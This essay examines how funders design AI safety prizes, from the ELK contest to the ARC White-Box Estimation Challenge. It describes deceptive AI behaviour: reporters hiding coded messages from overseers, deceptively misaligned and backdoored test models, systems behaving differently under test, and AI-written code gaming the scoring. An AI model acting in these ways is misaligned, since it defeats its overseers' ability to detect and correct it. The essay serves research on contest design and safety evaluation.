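The proposal also depends on a result much harder to measure than perplexity. Companies could cross a limit once people understood and monitored AI systems well enough, but someone would have to define "well enough" and decide when people had met that standard. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki does not say who would decide.

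### When part of a specification is worth buying

Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party enforces it. They argue that its gaps make it incomplete rather than harmful, and that companies could later add rules for other kinds of progress. The limit would provide more time, but companies would keep discovering better training methods and could use them all at once if the limit ended.

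Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a limit on pretraining could slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as capability among the best such models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could cut the speed of progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into the remaining methods.

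The same argument can justify paying for part of a safety result, provided that the part is useful without the rest. The pneumococcal specification, for example, did not require a vaccine to cover every strain. Children still benefited from protection against the strains the vaccine did cover, even though some of the others became more common. Similarly, a tool that finds security flaws in the computers that run AI systems is useful even if it misses some, because each repaired flaw leaves attackers one fewer way in. But honesty in 60 per cent of situations is worth much less if the AI system can tell which situations those are, because it can deceive its operators in the others.

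The funder must also ensure that enough people work on the parts the payment does not cover. Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving easily measured tasks to some workers and hard-to-measure tasks to others. A funder could offer a prize for test scores and pay separate salaries for research into whether the tests measure what they are meant to. This works only if the salaries are high enough to keep those researchers from pursuing the prize instead.

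A partial result can do harm if people mistake it for a complete one. A company that wins a prize for passing 1,000 honesty tests may advertise its system as honest, and its customers may then check the system's work less carefully. The funder can reduce this risk by naming the prize after the tests and publishing what they don't cover.

Larsen and colleagues expect to amend the perplexity limit as companies find loopholes. A funder has less freedom to amend a prize, because teams will not invest in meeting terms that may change. The funder could instead offer a series of smaller prizes, keeping the terms of each one fixed and closing any loopholes in the next.

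## Safety prizes decided by expert judgement

A funder that cannot write a complete specification can ask experts to decide which entries deserve the money. Most AI safety prizes so far have worked this way. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran one of the largest in early 2022. Its subject was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows instead of what a human would believe.

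### The diamond and the hacked camera

In a thought experiment, people use a camera to watch a diamond on a pedestal in a vault. An AI system called the predictor has learned to forecast what the camera will show next. To forecast well, it has to keep track of what is happening in the vault, including any burglary. A second system, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

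A thief then takes the diamond and hacks the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The predictor's calculations include the theft, but the reporter's answer depends on which of two methods it learned in training. A direct translator bases its answer on the predictor's calculations, so it answers no, while a human simulator bases its answer on what a person watching the video would believe, so it answers yes.

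| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft with a hacked camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

People train the reporter by marking its answers. In the first two cases both methods give the right answer, so both get the same marks. In the third, people who trust the camera would mark the true answer wrong. Training also tends to produce whichever method is simpler, and simulating a person may be much simpler than translating the workings of a system that represents the world in an unfamiliar way. More cameras would help only until someone, or the AI system itself, tampered with those too.

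### Winning by surviving counterexamples

Each entrant to the contest proposed a way of training the reporter meant to produce a direct translator. The judges then looked for a counterexample, a possible world in which the trained reporter would give clearly false answers even though it had the information to answer correctly. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features that such a world might have. One was that translation takes vastly more computation than simulating a person, and another was that a hacked camera never leaves any sign that something is wrong.

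An entry won at least $5,000 if it would still work in a world with all nine features, so that the judges needed a new feature to defeat it. Entrants could also argue that some of the features were impossible. The contest was feasible because entrants did not have to solve ELK, and nobody knows how to test directly for a solution. A judge can show that a strategy fails by describing a single case. But if three judges cannot think of a case, a fourth might, so a win meant only that the entry had overcome the known objections.

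The list could grow during the contest. If several people sent in similar ideas, the organisers might publish the idea with a counterexample that every later entry had to address. An entrant in February could therefore face a harder test than one in January. To make up for this, the organisers offered to read rough outlines and tell people whether they were on the right track.

The organisers promised $50,000 for a proposal they had not already considered, if it looked promising enough or if they needed a new idea to break it. They offered smaller sums for promising ideas they already knew and for new counterexamples that entrants found themselves. They kept final discretion over the awards and warned that the rules "aren't fully precise".

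### How the judges broke two winning ideas

Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest award listed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, for proposing that the reporter should be continuous. Suppose a robber puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, then steals the real diamond behind it. The robber repeats the attempt, halving the time it takes to raise the screen each time. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so a viewer sees nothing unusual.

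The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and a direct translator reports a theft both times. A human simulator reports a theft on the ninth, because a viewer would have seen the screen go up, but a safe diamond on the tenth. This sudden change could reveal the simulator. During training, one could look for pairs of situations in which the predictor's internal state is nearly identical, and penalise the reporter for giving very different answers.

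The judges replied that similar internal states need not represent similar events. A predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and adding the word "not" to one of them would barely alter the text but could make it describe a very different room. The direct translator would then have to change its answer abruptly, so the penalty could favour the human simulator. Requiring the predictor to store its knowledge more smoothly does not solve this, because small differences in events can have large effects. For example, pushing a ball slightly harder may leave it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. The idea failed, but it won a prize because this objection was not on the list.

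The most popular winning idea was to make the reporter useful to a second AI. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* names 16 people or teams who proposed versions of it, compared with 13 for the other five winning ideas together. The idea improves on a simpler proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answer whether or not someone has hacked the camera. But a reporter could earn this reward by picking at random among the explanations that fit the video. The judges had already listed that counterexample, so the best entries with the simpler proposal received only a $1,000 honourable mention.

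In the improved version, the reporter's answers go to another AI system, whose task is usually to guess the predictor's internal state, and the reporter earns a reward if its answers help. Random answers no longer win easily, and true ones should be useful. The judges pointed out that the reporter could send the other system a coded message. For example, "The diamond is there" and "There is the diamond" mean the same to a person, but the choice between them can carry information. The judges assumed that such codes are essentially always available, so entries that failed in this way also received only $1,000.

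Better entries limited the reporter to answers such as yes or no, and required all its answers to be consistent with one another. To break these entries, the judges had to suppose that the reporter could hide its code in answers about facts that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Ruling out irrelevant questions like that one would not be enough, because once people suspect tampering, they are also unsure about many relevant facts, including whether any tampering took place. The judges did not know whether such a code would be practical. They awarded these entries prizes because they considered it a substantial new assumption.

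The difference between $1,000 and at least $5,000 could therefore depend on how the judges classified an assumption. Another family of entries penalised the reporter for using too many parts of the predictor. The judges found a counterexample that was technically new but had the same structure as a listed one, and they admitted that the rule did not settle whether these entries deserved a prize.

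### What $274,000 bought

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. Nobody received the advertised $50,000. The center's researchers were surprised by the number and quality of the entries, several of which contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. But most entries explored approaches the researchers had already considered, and entrants converged on the same ideas more than they had expected. The researchers acknowledged "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. They expected that they had made mistakes but said they had no time to correct them.

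By its own standard, the contest did not produce a solution, since the judges found a counterexample to every family of winning proposals. But a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing to it. For that purpose, $274,000 paid for 197 serious attempts at about $1,400 each, not counting the judges' time. The better measure would be how many entrants went on working on ELK or related problems, which the organisers did not report in their results.

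The list of winners gives a little evidence about whether the ELK prizes brought new people into alignment. Thane Ruthenis won a prize and later won $11,000 in another alignment contest, which is what the organisers would have hoped for. Others were already in the field. Abram Demski had won an alignment prize in 2018, and Holden Karnofsky was on the organisers' board, so he could not collect the $15,000 his entries would have earned in the first round. Paying established researchers may have turned their attention to ELK, but it did not bring new people into alignment.

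The Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched a contest with a numerical score in 2026. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* described ARC's earlier prizes as either "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda", which fits the purpose ARC had stated in 2022. The description also suggests that a judged contest is easier to justify as teaching than as a way of buying results the funder needs for its own work.

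### Other contests for ideas

Other funders have used expert judges to reward finished research, early ideas and new tests. The table shows what each contest paid for.

| Contest | What the judges rewarded | Entries | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round, 2017 | Useful work on alignment | More than 40 | $15,000 to six winners |
| AI Alignment Prize, fourth round, 2018 | The same | 10 | $20,000 in four prizes |
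| ELK contest, 2022 | Strategies that took a new counterexample to break | 197 | $274,000 in 56 awards |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023 | New ideas on two alignment problems | 118 | $61,000 in seven prizes, plus mentions of $1,000 |
| SafeBench, 2024–2025 | New tests of AI safety | Nearly 100 | $250,000 in eight prizes |
| Corrigibility prizes, July and September 2026 | Good research already done | No application needed | $75,000 to about two dozen researchers |

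The AI Alignment Prize began with a purse of $5,000. In *AI alignment prize winners and next round*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) tripled it because the entries were better and more numerous than they had hoped. A year later the purse was larger, but Slepnev's *Announcement* of the fourth-round winners reports only 10 entries in five and a half months, compared with more than 40 in the prize's first two months. The first round may have collected ideas that people had been developing for years, a backlog that later rounds could not draw on again.

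One researcher who did not enter the contest said that a competitive entry would have taken about a month. In the fourth round, the prize money averaged $2,000 per entry, which is little for a month of skilled work with no guarantee of payment. The people most likely to enter were therefore those who had already done the work for another reason. One winner had developed an idea over several months, partly for a job application and partly for a university statistics project.

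A reader objected when a prize went to a 67-page paper begun before the contest, arguing that if the aim was to stimulate new work, this money had bought nothing. One of the people behind the prize replied that good alignment work should be well paid, and that money "saved" by excluding such papers would stay with the donor instead of going to a researcher. Under a rule that paid only for work the prize had caused, every winner would also have to pretend that the prize was the reason for the work. This reply is persuasive against such a rule but doesn't address the reader's point about value. A funder comparing a prize with a grant needs to know how much extra research each produces, even if it never asks winners whether the prize prompted their work.

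AI Alignment Awards ran two contests with much larger advertised prizes. One was about goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. For example, a delivery robot trained in buildings where every exit has a green sign might learn to look for green signs instead of exits. The other was about the shutdown problem, the problem of designing a capable system that people can switch off and that does not try to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, supported the shutdown contest with a $75,000 grant.

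AI Alignment Awards advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000. Its highest prize, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley, who proved theorems about why the shutdown problem is hard and proposed training AI systems to have no preference between being shut down sooner or later.

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two sensible requirements for such a system conflict. The first is that if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the system should choose the one with the higher average score. The second is that if an action scores higher both when shutdown happens and when it does not, the system should choose it, so that it never sacrifices anything to change the chance of shutdown. The invented figures below show the conflict.

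| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |

The system should prefer B to A, because B scores higher whether or not shutdown happens. It should prefer C to B, because they have the same chance of shutdown and C has a higher average score. For the same two reasons, it should prefer D to C and A to D. These preferences are circular, so no consistent system can meet both requirements. Anyone can check this argument in a few minutes, but experts were needed to decide that it mattered. Nate Soares, one of the judges, expected it to be useful for analysing proposed solutions.

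Other awards depended on judgement alone. When AI Alignment Awards published its results, the judge John Wentworth commented that Ruthenis's proposal on goal misgeneralisation "isn't particularly promising", as Ruthenis had recognised. It still won $11,000 because it showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. A contest that paid only for solutions would have awarded no money, even for Ruthenis's insight or Snyder's proof. But because the judges have this flexibility, entrants cannot tell in advance what will win.

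### SafeBench and the market for tests

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, used its SafeBench competition to pay for benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring AI systems. In March 2024 it announced three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Because the number and size of the prizes were fixed, entrants did not have to guess how much the judges would award, and the organisers paid the full $250,000.

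According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the judges looked at how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easily researchers could evaluate the results. A benchmark also had to separate safety from general ability. Otherwise, a developer could raise a system's safety score just by making the system more capable.

One of the winners, Cybench, consists of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. By the time it won, Anthropic and the American and British government AI institutes had already used it to test leading models. That is better evidence of value than a judge's opinion, since these organisations had judged the test worth running themselves. Cybench was therefore useful before its creators received any prize money. Another winner, AgentDojo, measures whether attackers can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions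 in the data it reads. It has 97 tasks and more than 600 security tests.

Poser, which won $20,000, comes closest to the problem in the ELK contest. Its creators trained 324 pairs of models. In each pair, one model consistently behaves well and the other is deceptively misaligned, and the task is to tell them apart by examining their internals. The creators know which is which, so Poser has the answer key that ELK lacks. A funder could offer a prize for the best detector and score entries automatically. But a method that catches models deliberately trained to deceive may miss deception that develops in some other way, so the funder would still need evidence that the test is valid.

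SafeBench paid about $2,500 per entry on average. That is far too little to fund a team building a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, so most entrants must have had salaries or grants from elsewhere. Entrants could also submit existing papers released after the competition's launch. The competition probably did more to draw attention to safety benchmarks and reward good ones than to fund them.

### Rewarding corrigibility research after the fact

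Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to keep people in control of it, including by accepting correction and pointing out its own flaws. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, Harms (2026) promised at least $200,000 for corrigibility research in 2026, about half in grants and half in retroactive prizes. Researchers do not have to apply for the prizes, because Harms, the fund's only manager, looks for good work and invites suggestions by email. Harms can therefore judge completed research rather than proposals.

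Harms awarded $27,000 in July and another $48,000 in September, and hoped to award more than $60,000 in December. One prize of $14,000 went to Rubi Hudson for a method of constructing goals that an AI system will allow people to change. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) called it perhaps the clearest advance of the past year. But Harms acknowledged in *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* having missed the paper when it came out. A prize that doesn't require applications can reward only work that the judge finds.

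Harms would like the awards to become regular, predictable and large, so that researchers aim for them, but cannot guarantee that the fund will continue. The first awards were ad hoc, and Harms says their sizes reflect "only my single perspective". Harms also passed over several of the field's founders to favour people who had not yet made their names. An award probably helps their careers more than it would help a founder's, but favouring them makes future awards harder to predict from the quality of the work alone.

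The fund encourages investors to pay researchers now in return for a share of any later prize. This would help researchers who would otherwise work for years before being paid. But the investor would have to bet that one person will like the work and still have money to award.

The same fund's grants offer a rough comparison. Harms gave $132,000 to eight applicants, an average of $16,500, and chose many of them because they were newcomers who might move into alignment. The ELK contest averaged less than $5,000 per award and reached many more people, but it paid for ideas, while most of the grants pay for a period of work. Hudson received both the $14,000 prize and $20,000 for a new research group, so the winner of a retroactive prize may still need push funding to produce the next result.

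### Judging when AI writes the entries

If an expert needs two hours to assess a proposal and is paid $100 an hour, judging the 197 ELK entries would take about ten working weeks and cost roughly $39,000. If AI tools brought in ten times as many entries, judging would take about two years and cost $394,000, which is more than the contest paid in prizes. Most of the additional entries would probably be poor, but judges would still have to read them to identify any good ones.

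Academic conferences already face this problem. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, ran a commercial detector on the 969 submissions to its position paper track. Position papers argue for a view, so they resemble contest essays. The detector flagged 273 submissions (28 per cent) as substantially written by AI, and the conference asked their authors for records showing that they had followed its rules on AI use.

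STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five submissions for 2027. It also makes submissions public under their authors' names and requires a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says it adopted these rules because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The public list still reached 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 at previous conferences. A per-author limit restrains the most prolific authors but doesn't stop total submissions from rising when more people submit.

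ICLR, another machine learning conference, allows 20 papers per author in 2027 but only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field. A safety prize could copy this rule, but a newcomer with two good ideas would then have to choose between them, and the ELK contest was meant to attract newcomers. The ELK organisers instead let people enter as often as they liked but paid little more than the value of their best entry. That removes the reward for sending ten versions of a winning idea, but it doesn't discourage someone with no good ideas from sending ten bad ones in the hope that a judge will like one.

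AI systems can help to read the entries as well as write them. Harms (2026), in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, tested this on grant applications, which pose much the same problem. Harms read more than 100 applications, judged about three-quarters of them unpromising, and then had Anthropic's Claude assess 93 independently. The two gave the same rating in 73 per cent of cases, but Harms notes that rating every application "Not Promising" would have produced more agreement.

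The disagreements were more useful. Harms's and Claude's judgements of whether an application was promising differed in about a fifth of cases. After another look, Harms switched to Claude's judgement in roughly two-thirds of these. Most changes were from promising to unpromising, but some applications that a single tired reader would have rejected got a second chance. The check took about 13 hours, and Harms could do other work during much of it.

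Claude also made mistakes that an entrant could exploit. It gave an applicant credit for software that passed as many tests as the application claimed, although Harms was not worried about that kind of fraud. It also recommended two applicants whose references to Harms's work seemed superficial to Harms and whose applications read as though AI had written them. Claude still recommended them after Harms pointed this out. If entrants knew that Claude would judge a prize, they could test drafts on it until one scored well. Harms used Claude only to prompt a second look, and made the final choices personally.

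Judges can also ask for less text. AI Alignment Awards began with 500-word summaries, and Akash, one of its organisers, explained that it often requested longer versions of promising ones. This saves entrants and judges effort when a good summary is hard to write. An AI system can now produce hundreds of plausible summaries in an hour, so the first stage no longer filters out people who haven't thought about the problem. STOC's video and a live conversation are both harder to fake. Harms held video calls with a handful of uncertain finalists, but only after the written applications had cut the field to a manageable number.

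### Who sits on the panel

AI Alignment Awards drew criticism for its judges before anyone had won. One machine learning researcher counted one first-author paper at the field's top conferences between the four announced judges. The researcher respected the judges but thought outsiders would see a community that had hundreds of thousands of dollars and still could not persuade one senior scientist to take its ideas seriously. Another critic said the combination of large prizes, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle would look suspicious. The first critic later guessed that more than 60 per cent of colleagues in their laboratory would react in these ways if they looked at the list of judges.

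The organisers replied that very few people had thought hard about these two problems. One of the judges had led the first paper on goal misgeneralisation, and another had led a founding paper on corrigibility. The contest was not aimed mainly at established researchers, and the machine learning researchers who saw the plans beforehand had not found the panel especially strange. The organisers agreed that precise criteria and a more varied panel would be better, other things being equal, but they thought nobody had yet defined the problems well enough to make the criteria precise.

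Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on the prize's purpose. A student deciding whether to spend a weekend on a 500-word idea may care most about useful feedback, which specialists can give. A professor deciding whether to redirect a laboratory needs to believe that the panel will recognise good work from outside its own tradition. SafeBench appointed judges from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Chicago alongside the director of the Center for AI Safety, which was easier because many computer scientists know how to assess a benchmark. Judging would be hardest for a panel asked to rule that alignment had been solved, since the experts disagree about what a solution would look like.

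In a small field, the judges usually know many of the entrants. The Alignment Research Center refused to pay its own board member, and AI Alignment Awards withheld one adviser's share of a team prize. Harms will not give money to family members or to colleagues at the same research institute. These rules prevent the most obvious favouritism, but they also exclude some of the people best able to do the work, and they cannot stop judges from preferring familiar ways of thinking.

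Judges can make that preference easier to detect by publishing their reasons. AI Alignment Awards printed a short comment on each winning entry, which shows what the judge liked but gives readers little to check. The Alignment Research Center published a counterexample to each family of winning proposals, which readers can try to refute. Losing entrants received less information, because the organisers summarised the main ideas without explaining each decision.

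## Safety prizes decided by a score, a proof or a demonstrated failure

A funder needs fewer judges when a computer can score the entries. In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center, which had judged the ELK contest by hand, launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning contests. Entrants write a program that predicts the average output of a neural network from its weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. The program with the best accuracy, adjusted for how much computing it uses, wins.

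### Predicting a network's behaviour from its weights

The Alignment Research Center would eventually like to know whether an advanced AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. It argues that running the system on a huge number of inputs may not reveal this, because a highly intelligent system may recognize the tests and behave differently during them. A calculation based on the weights avoids this problem because it gives the system no test to recognize.

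*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the center hopes to use such calculations. Researchers would track the structures a model acquires during training and use them to estimate its chance of catastrophic failure. In principle, this estimate could reveal a danger too rare to appear even in millions of tests. Researchers would then train the model to lower the estimate.

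A single artificial neuron is a simple example of how calculation can replace testing. Suppose the neuron leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If its inputs follow the standard bell curve, a mathematician can work out that its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, without running it. An estimate from 100 random trials would typically be off by about 0.06.

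The contest's networks have hundreds of neurons in each layer, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs:

*h*<sup>(0)</sup> = *X*, and *h*<sup>(ℓ)</sup> = ReLU(*W*<sup>(ℓ)</sup>*h*<sup>(ℓ−1)</sup>) for each layer ℓ.

Here *X* is a list of random inputs, *W*<sup>(ℓ)</sup> contains the weights of layer ℓ, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Entrants estimate the average of each number in the final layer. The calculation gets harder with depth because the numbers stop following a bell curve and become related to one another in complicated ways.

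504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, an entrant's account of Phase 2, gives the score for each network as

MSE × max(0.1, *C*/*B*).

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the entrant's estimates and the right answers. *C* is the amount of computation the program used, and *B* is the budget. Lower scores are better, and an entrant gains nothing by using less than a tenth of the budget. Running the network on twice as many random inputs halves the expected squared error but also doubles *C*, so the score stays about the same. Entrants therefore cannot win just by running the network more times and need a better method.

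The organisers changed the networks twice.

| Phase | Neurons per layer | Layers | Budget per network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from May 2026 | 256 | 8 | 68 billion operations | None |
| Phase 1, from June | 256 | 32 | 272 billion operations | $50,000 |
| Phase 2, until 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 trillion operations | $100,000 |

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced prizes totaling $150,000. Of this, $120,000 is for the best scores, including a $50,000 first prize in Phase 2, and $30,000 is for the most valuable ideas.

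Nobody has an exact formula for the right answers, so the organisers estimate them by running each network on a huge number of inputs. In Phase 1 this took roughly 15,000 times as much computing as an entrant could use. The networks are very easy to make because their weights are random numbers. The organisers can therefore decide the prizes by running the entries on networks that nobody has seen, and can generate more if the leaders are too close to separate. Most safety tests, by contrast, have a limited set of questions, which entrants can learn to recognise.

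### What the contest has produced

The center strongly expected the best programs to avoid random trials entirely, but the leading methods in Phase 1 tended to use refined versions of random trials. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the organisers then made the networks wider and shallower so that methods based on calculation could compete. A funder that runs a contest in phases can correct its specification between phases without breaking its promise to existing entrants.

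The change had a large effect. In early September, 504aldo was in tenth place out of 139 with a score of 5.4 billionths, while plain random trials would have scored about 1,200 billionths. The leader scored about 2.7 billionths. These public standings do not count towards the prizes. Entrants expected the organisers to name the winners on 15 November.

504aldo began with a method the center had already published, which would have needed 3.7 times the computing budget at the size used in Phase 2. 504aldo reduced the computation to a quarter of the budget and found a way to add a correction that halved the error and needed little computation. This kind of engineering and experiment suits a contest because entrants can judge each change by its effect on the score.

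A network with random weights has not learned anything and has no aims, so a perfect solution to the contest would not reveal whether any real system is deceptive. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the plan to a proof by induction, which shows that a statement is true at the start and stays true at every later step. Random networks are part of the starting case. The later steps would follow the network through training, and Hilton expects them to be much more difficult. The contest pays for the part of the plan that the center can score, and the center's own researchers still have to work out the rest.

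The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used a trained model instead. Their $50,000 contest asked people to find a trigger, an input that sets off behaviour the model does not otherwise show. The organisers planted the trigger, so they know the answer. A trained model like this is closer to the practical problem than a random network is. However, an entrant could find the trigger by a lucky guess rather than by a method that would work on other models. A funder that wanted a general method would have to test each entry on many models with different triggers. Even then, the winning method might miss harmful behaviour that nobody had planted, as might a detector tested on the SafeBench winner Poser.

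### What the score could not capture

The computing budget proved hard to enforce. The contest measures computing with flopscope, a program that counts arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center warned at the launch that entrants could hack flopscope, and made them responsible for making sure their programs did not, even if an AI system wrote the code.

Even a contest scored by arithmetic needs an adjudicator to decide which scores are valid. In Phase 1, entrants could do calculations outside flopscope, and the organisers counted the time taken against them. The organisers banned this in Phase 2. The ban covers every method of avoiding flopscope's count, including those the rules do not list, and the organisers decide whether a file of stored numbers is "genuinely data". Software now checks every submission, AI agents help to examine suspicious ones, and a person reviews any that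 remain unclear.

jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, describes what happened when that phase closed. An entrant called mliston reported an error in flopscope that roughly halved the charge for certain operations. mliston's best public score had depended on the error, and mliston did not put it forward for a prize. The organisers also removed the two entries at the top of the public leaderboard without a public explanation. The better of the two had a score about 190 times as good as that of the entry that then took first place, and no published method could account for it.

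Entrants can also tailor a program to the networks they have seen. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner (2026) pointed out an entry that used exactly the same amount of computing on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which was very unlikely to happen by chance. Another entrant found that an AI model had fitted a solution to the public test cases, which a second AI system detected during an audit. The final run on new networks should remove any such advantage, but until then a misleading leaderboard can lead other entrants to pursue the wrong approaches.

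The score also gives entrants a reason to keep their methods secret. An earlier version of *A technique census of Phase 1* cites an entrant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 with better scores than the entrant's own, almost none of them publicly explained. The census concludes that "score prizes reward silence", while prizes for contributions reward publishing. Secrecy is a problem for the center because it wants methods it can adapt to trained networks, and a leaderboard score shows that a better method exists but not how it works.

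Many entrants did publish. By mid-August the contest forum had 53 discussions, and 14 more write-ups arrived within five days, including one of 82 pages. Some teams built directly on methods that others had described. 504aldo released everything during Phase 2, saying it was not going to catch the leaders. Other people copied the program, and 504aldo noticed on the leaderboard that at least one of them had reduced the method's cost by 7 to 22 per cent without losing accuracy. Teams with a real chance of winning probably knew the most, but they had much less reason to share.

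The organisers used two rules to counter this secrecy. The first requires a team to release its code under an open-source licence to collect a prize, or the money goes to the next team, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026). The second reserves $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that most improves the Alignment Research Center's understanding. The center is less interested in finely tuned constants and code that nobody can decipher, even if they score well, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026). Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* has a wider publication rule, under which the top ten teams must publish their code to appear in the final ranking.

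A fifth of the center's prize money therefore depends on expert judgement, as all the money in the ELK contest did. But the judges plan to concentrate on roughly the ten best-scoring entries, so they have much less to read and can spend their time deciding which of those entries contain a useful idea. They might never see a method with an excellent idea but a poor score.

### When coding agents write the entries

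AI systems wrote much of the code in the challenge. Claude generated every line of 504aldo's program, while 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit. The entrant behind the 82-page report used billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, and did not personally edit any code. This makes no difference to the score prizes, because a program's accuracy doesn't depend on who wrote it.

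Entrants' use of AI matters more for the ideas prize, because an AI system can produce a convincing explanation of code that works for some other reason. The center asks entrants to state how they used AI and to label any explanation they have not checked. Judges may skip a submission if they notice doubtful claims that are unlabeled. 504aldo labeled several explanations as unchecked, including a guess about how the leaders' methods worked.

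OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that the vast majority of participants in the company's Parameter Golf contest mentioned using coding agents. The contest drew more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants in eight weeks. Entrants had to train the best language model they could within ten minutes on eight powerful processors, and the model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes. OpenAI scored each model by how well it predicted text it had not seen. The cloud company Runpod contributed $1 million of computing.

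Agents made it easier to try unusual ideas and helped less experienced people take part. They also produced many small variations on the leading entries. When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other people's agents sometimes copied it and built on it. On some days OpenAI received hundreds of submissions, more than its staff could inspect, so it built an AI tool to pick out the ones that needed human review. OpenAI still reproduced every result on its main leaderboard.

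Organisers can handle many entries more easily in a scored contest than in an essay contest, because they need to examine only the entries near the top by hand, and they can rerun those. But checking still takes work, and every rule that software cannot enforce adds to it.

Extra entries may also add less variety than their number suggests. Four teams in the White-Box Estimation Challenge independently built the same set of 66,048 directions in which to test a network. One entrant suspected that such convergence came partly from the AI models people were using. If most entrants ask the same few models for ideas, 1,000 teams may explore only slightly more ideas than 100 teams would.

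A funder with a reliable score could also run AI agents itself. Anthropic had agents work on ten alignment failures, and the agents' methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers on the benchmarks it used. The best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate test based on longer conversations. A prize still attracts people who have unusual ideas and bring their own computing. But when most of the work is trying thousands of variations, paying for the computing directly may be cheaper and would avoid the secrecy.

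### Proofs that a computer can check

A prize for a mathematical proof leaves the adjudicator with even less to decide. Lean is a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. A funder can state a theorem in Lean and promise to pay for a proof. Lean's checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Entrants can run the same check before they submit, so they know whether they have met the condition. Nobody has to trust the entrant or even understand the proof, which is useful when AI systems can write proofs that few people can follow.

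The funder still has to check that the formal statement means what the funder intended. In Lean, for example, dividing by zero gives zero. Suppose a funder defines a system's failure rate as its failures divided by its trials, and offers a prize for a procedure that provably keeps this rate below one in a million. An entrant could submit a procedure that never runs a trial. Its failure rate would be zero divided by zero, which is zero in Lean, so the proof would be correct even though the procedure is useless. Several mathematicians should therefore read the statement, and try to satisfy it in useless ways, before the funder promises money.

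In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a version for Lean. The conjecture implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement or schedule, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes this proof and OpenAI's proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

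A large prize for a precisely stated problem used to persuade a few specialists to spend years on it. Given these results, such a prize may now mainly pay for time on the strongest AI models. AI companies and their research partners have an advantage because they can use models that have not been released. A prize is unlikely to be their main reason for trying. A funder with a well-defined question might get an answer sooner by asking one of these companies to work on it.

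The Alignment Research Center did this with a conjecture from its own research. Its broader theory is that for any computation with random inputs, some "mechanistic" method estimates the average output at least as well as random trials do. A mechanistic method works from the structure of the computation instead of running it on examples. But the center has defined "mechanistic" only informally, so nobody can check this theory in Lean.

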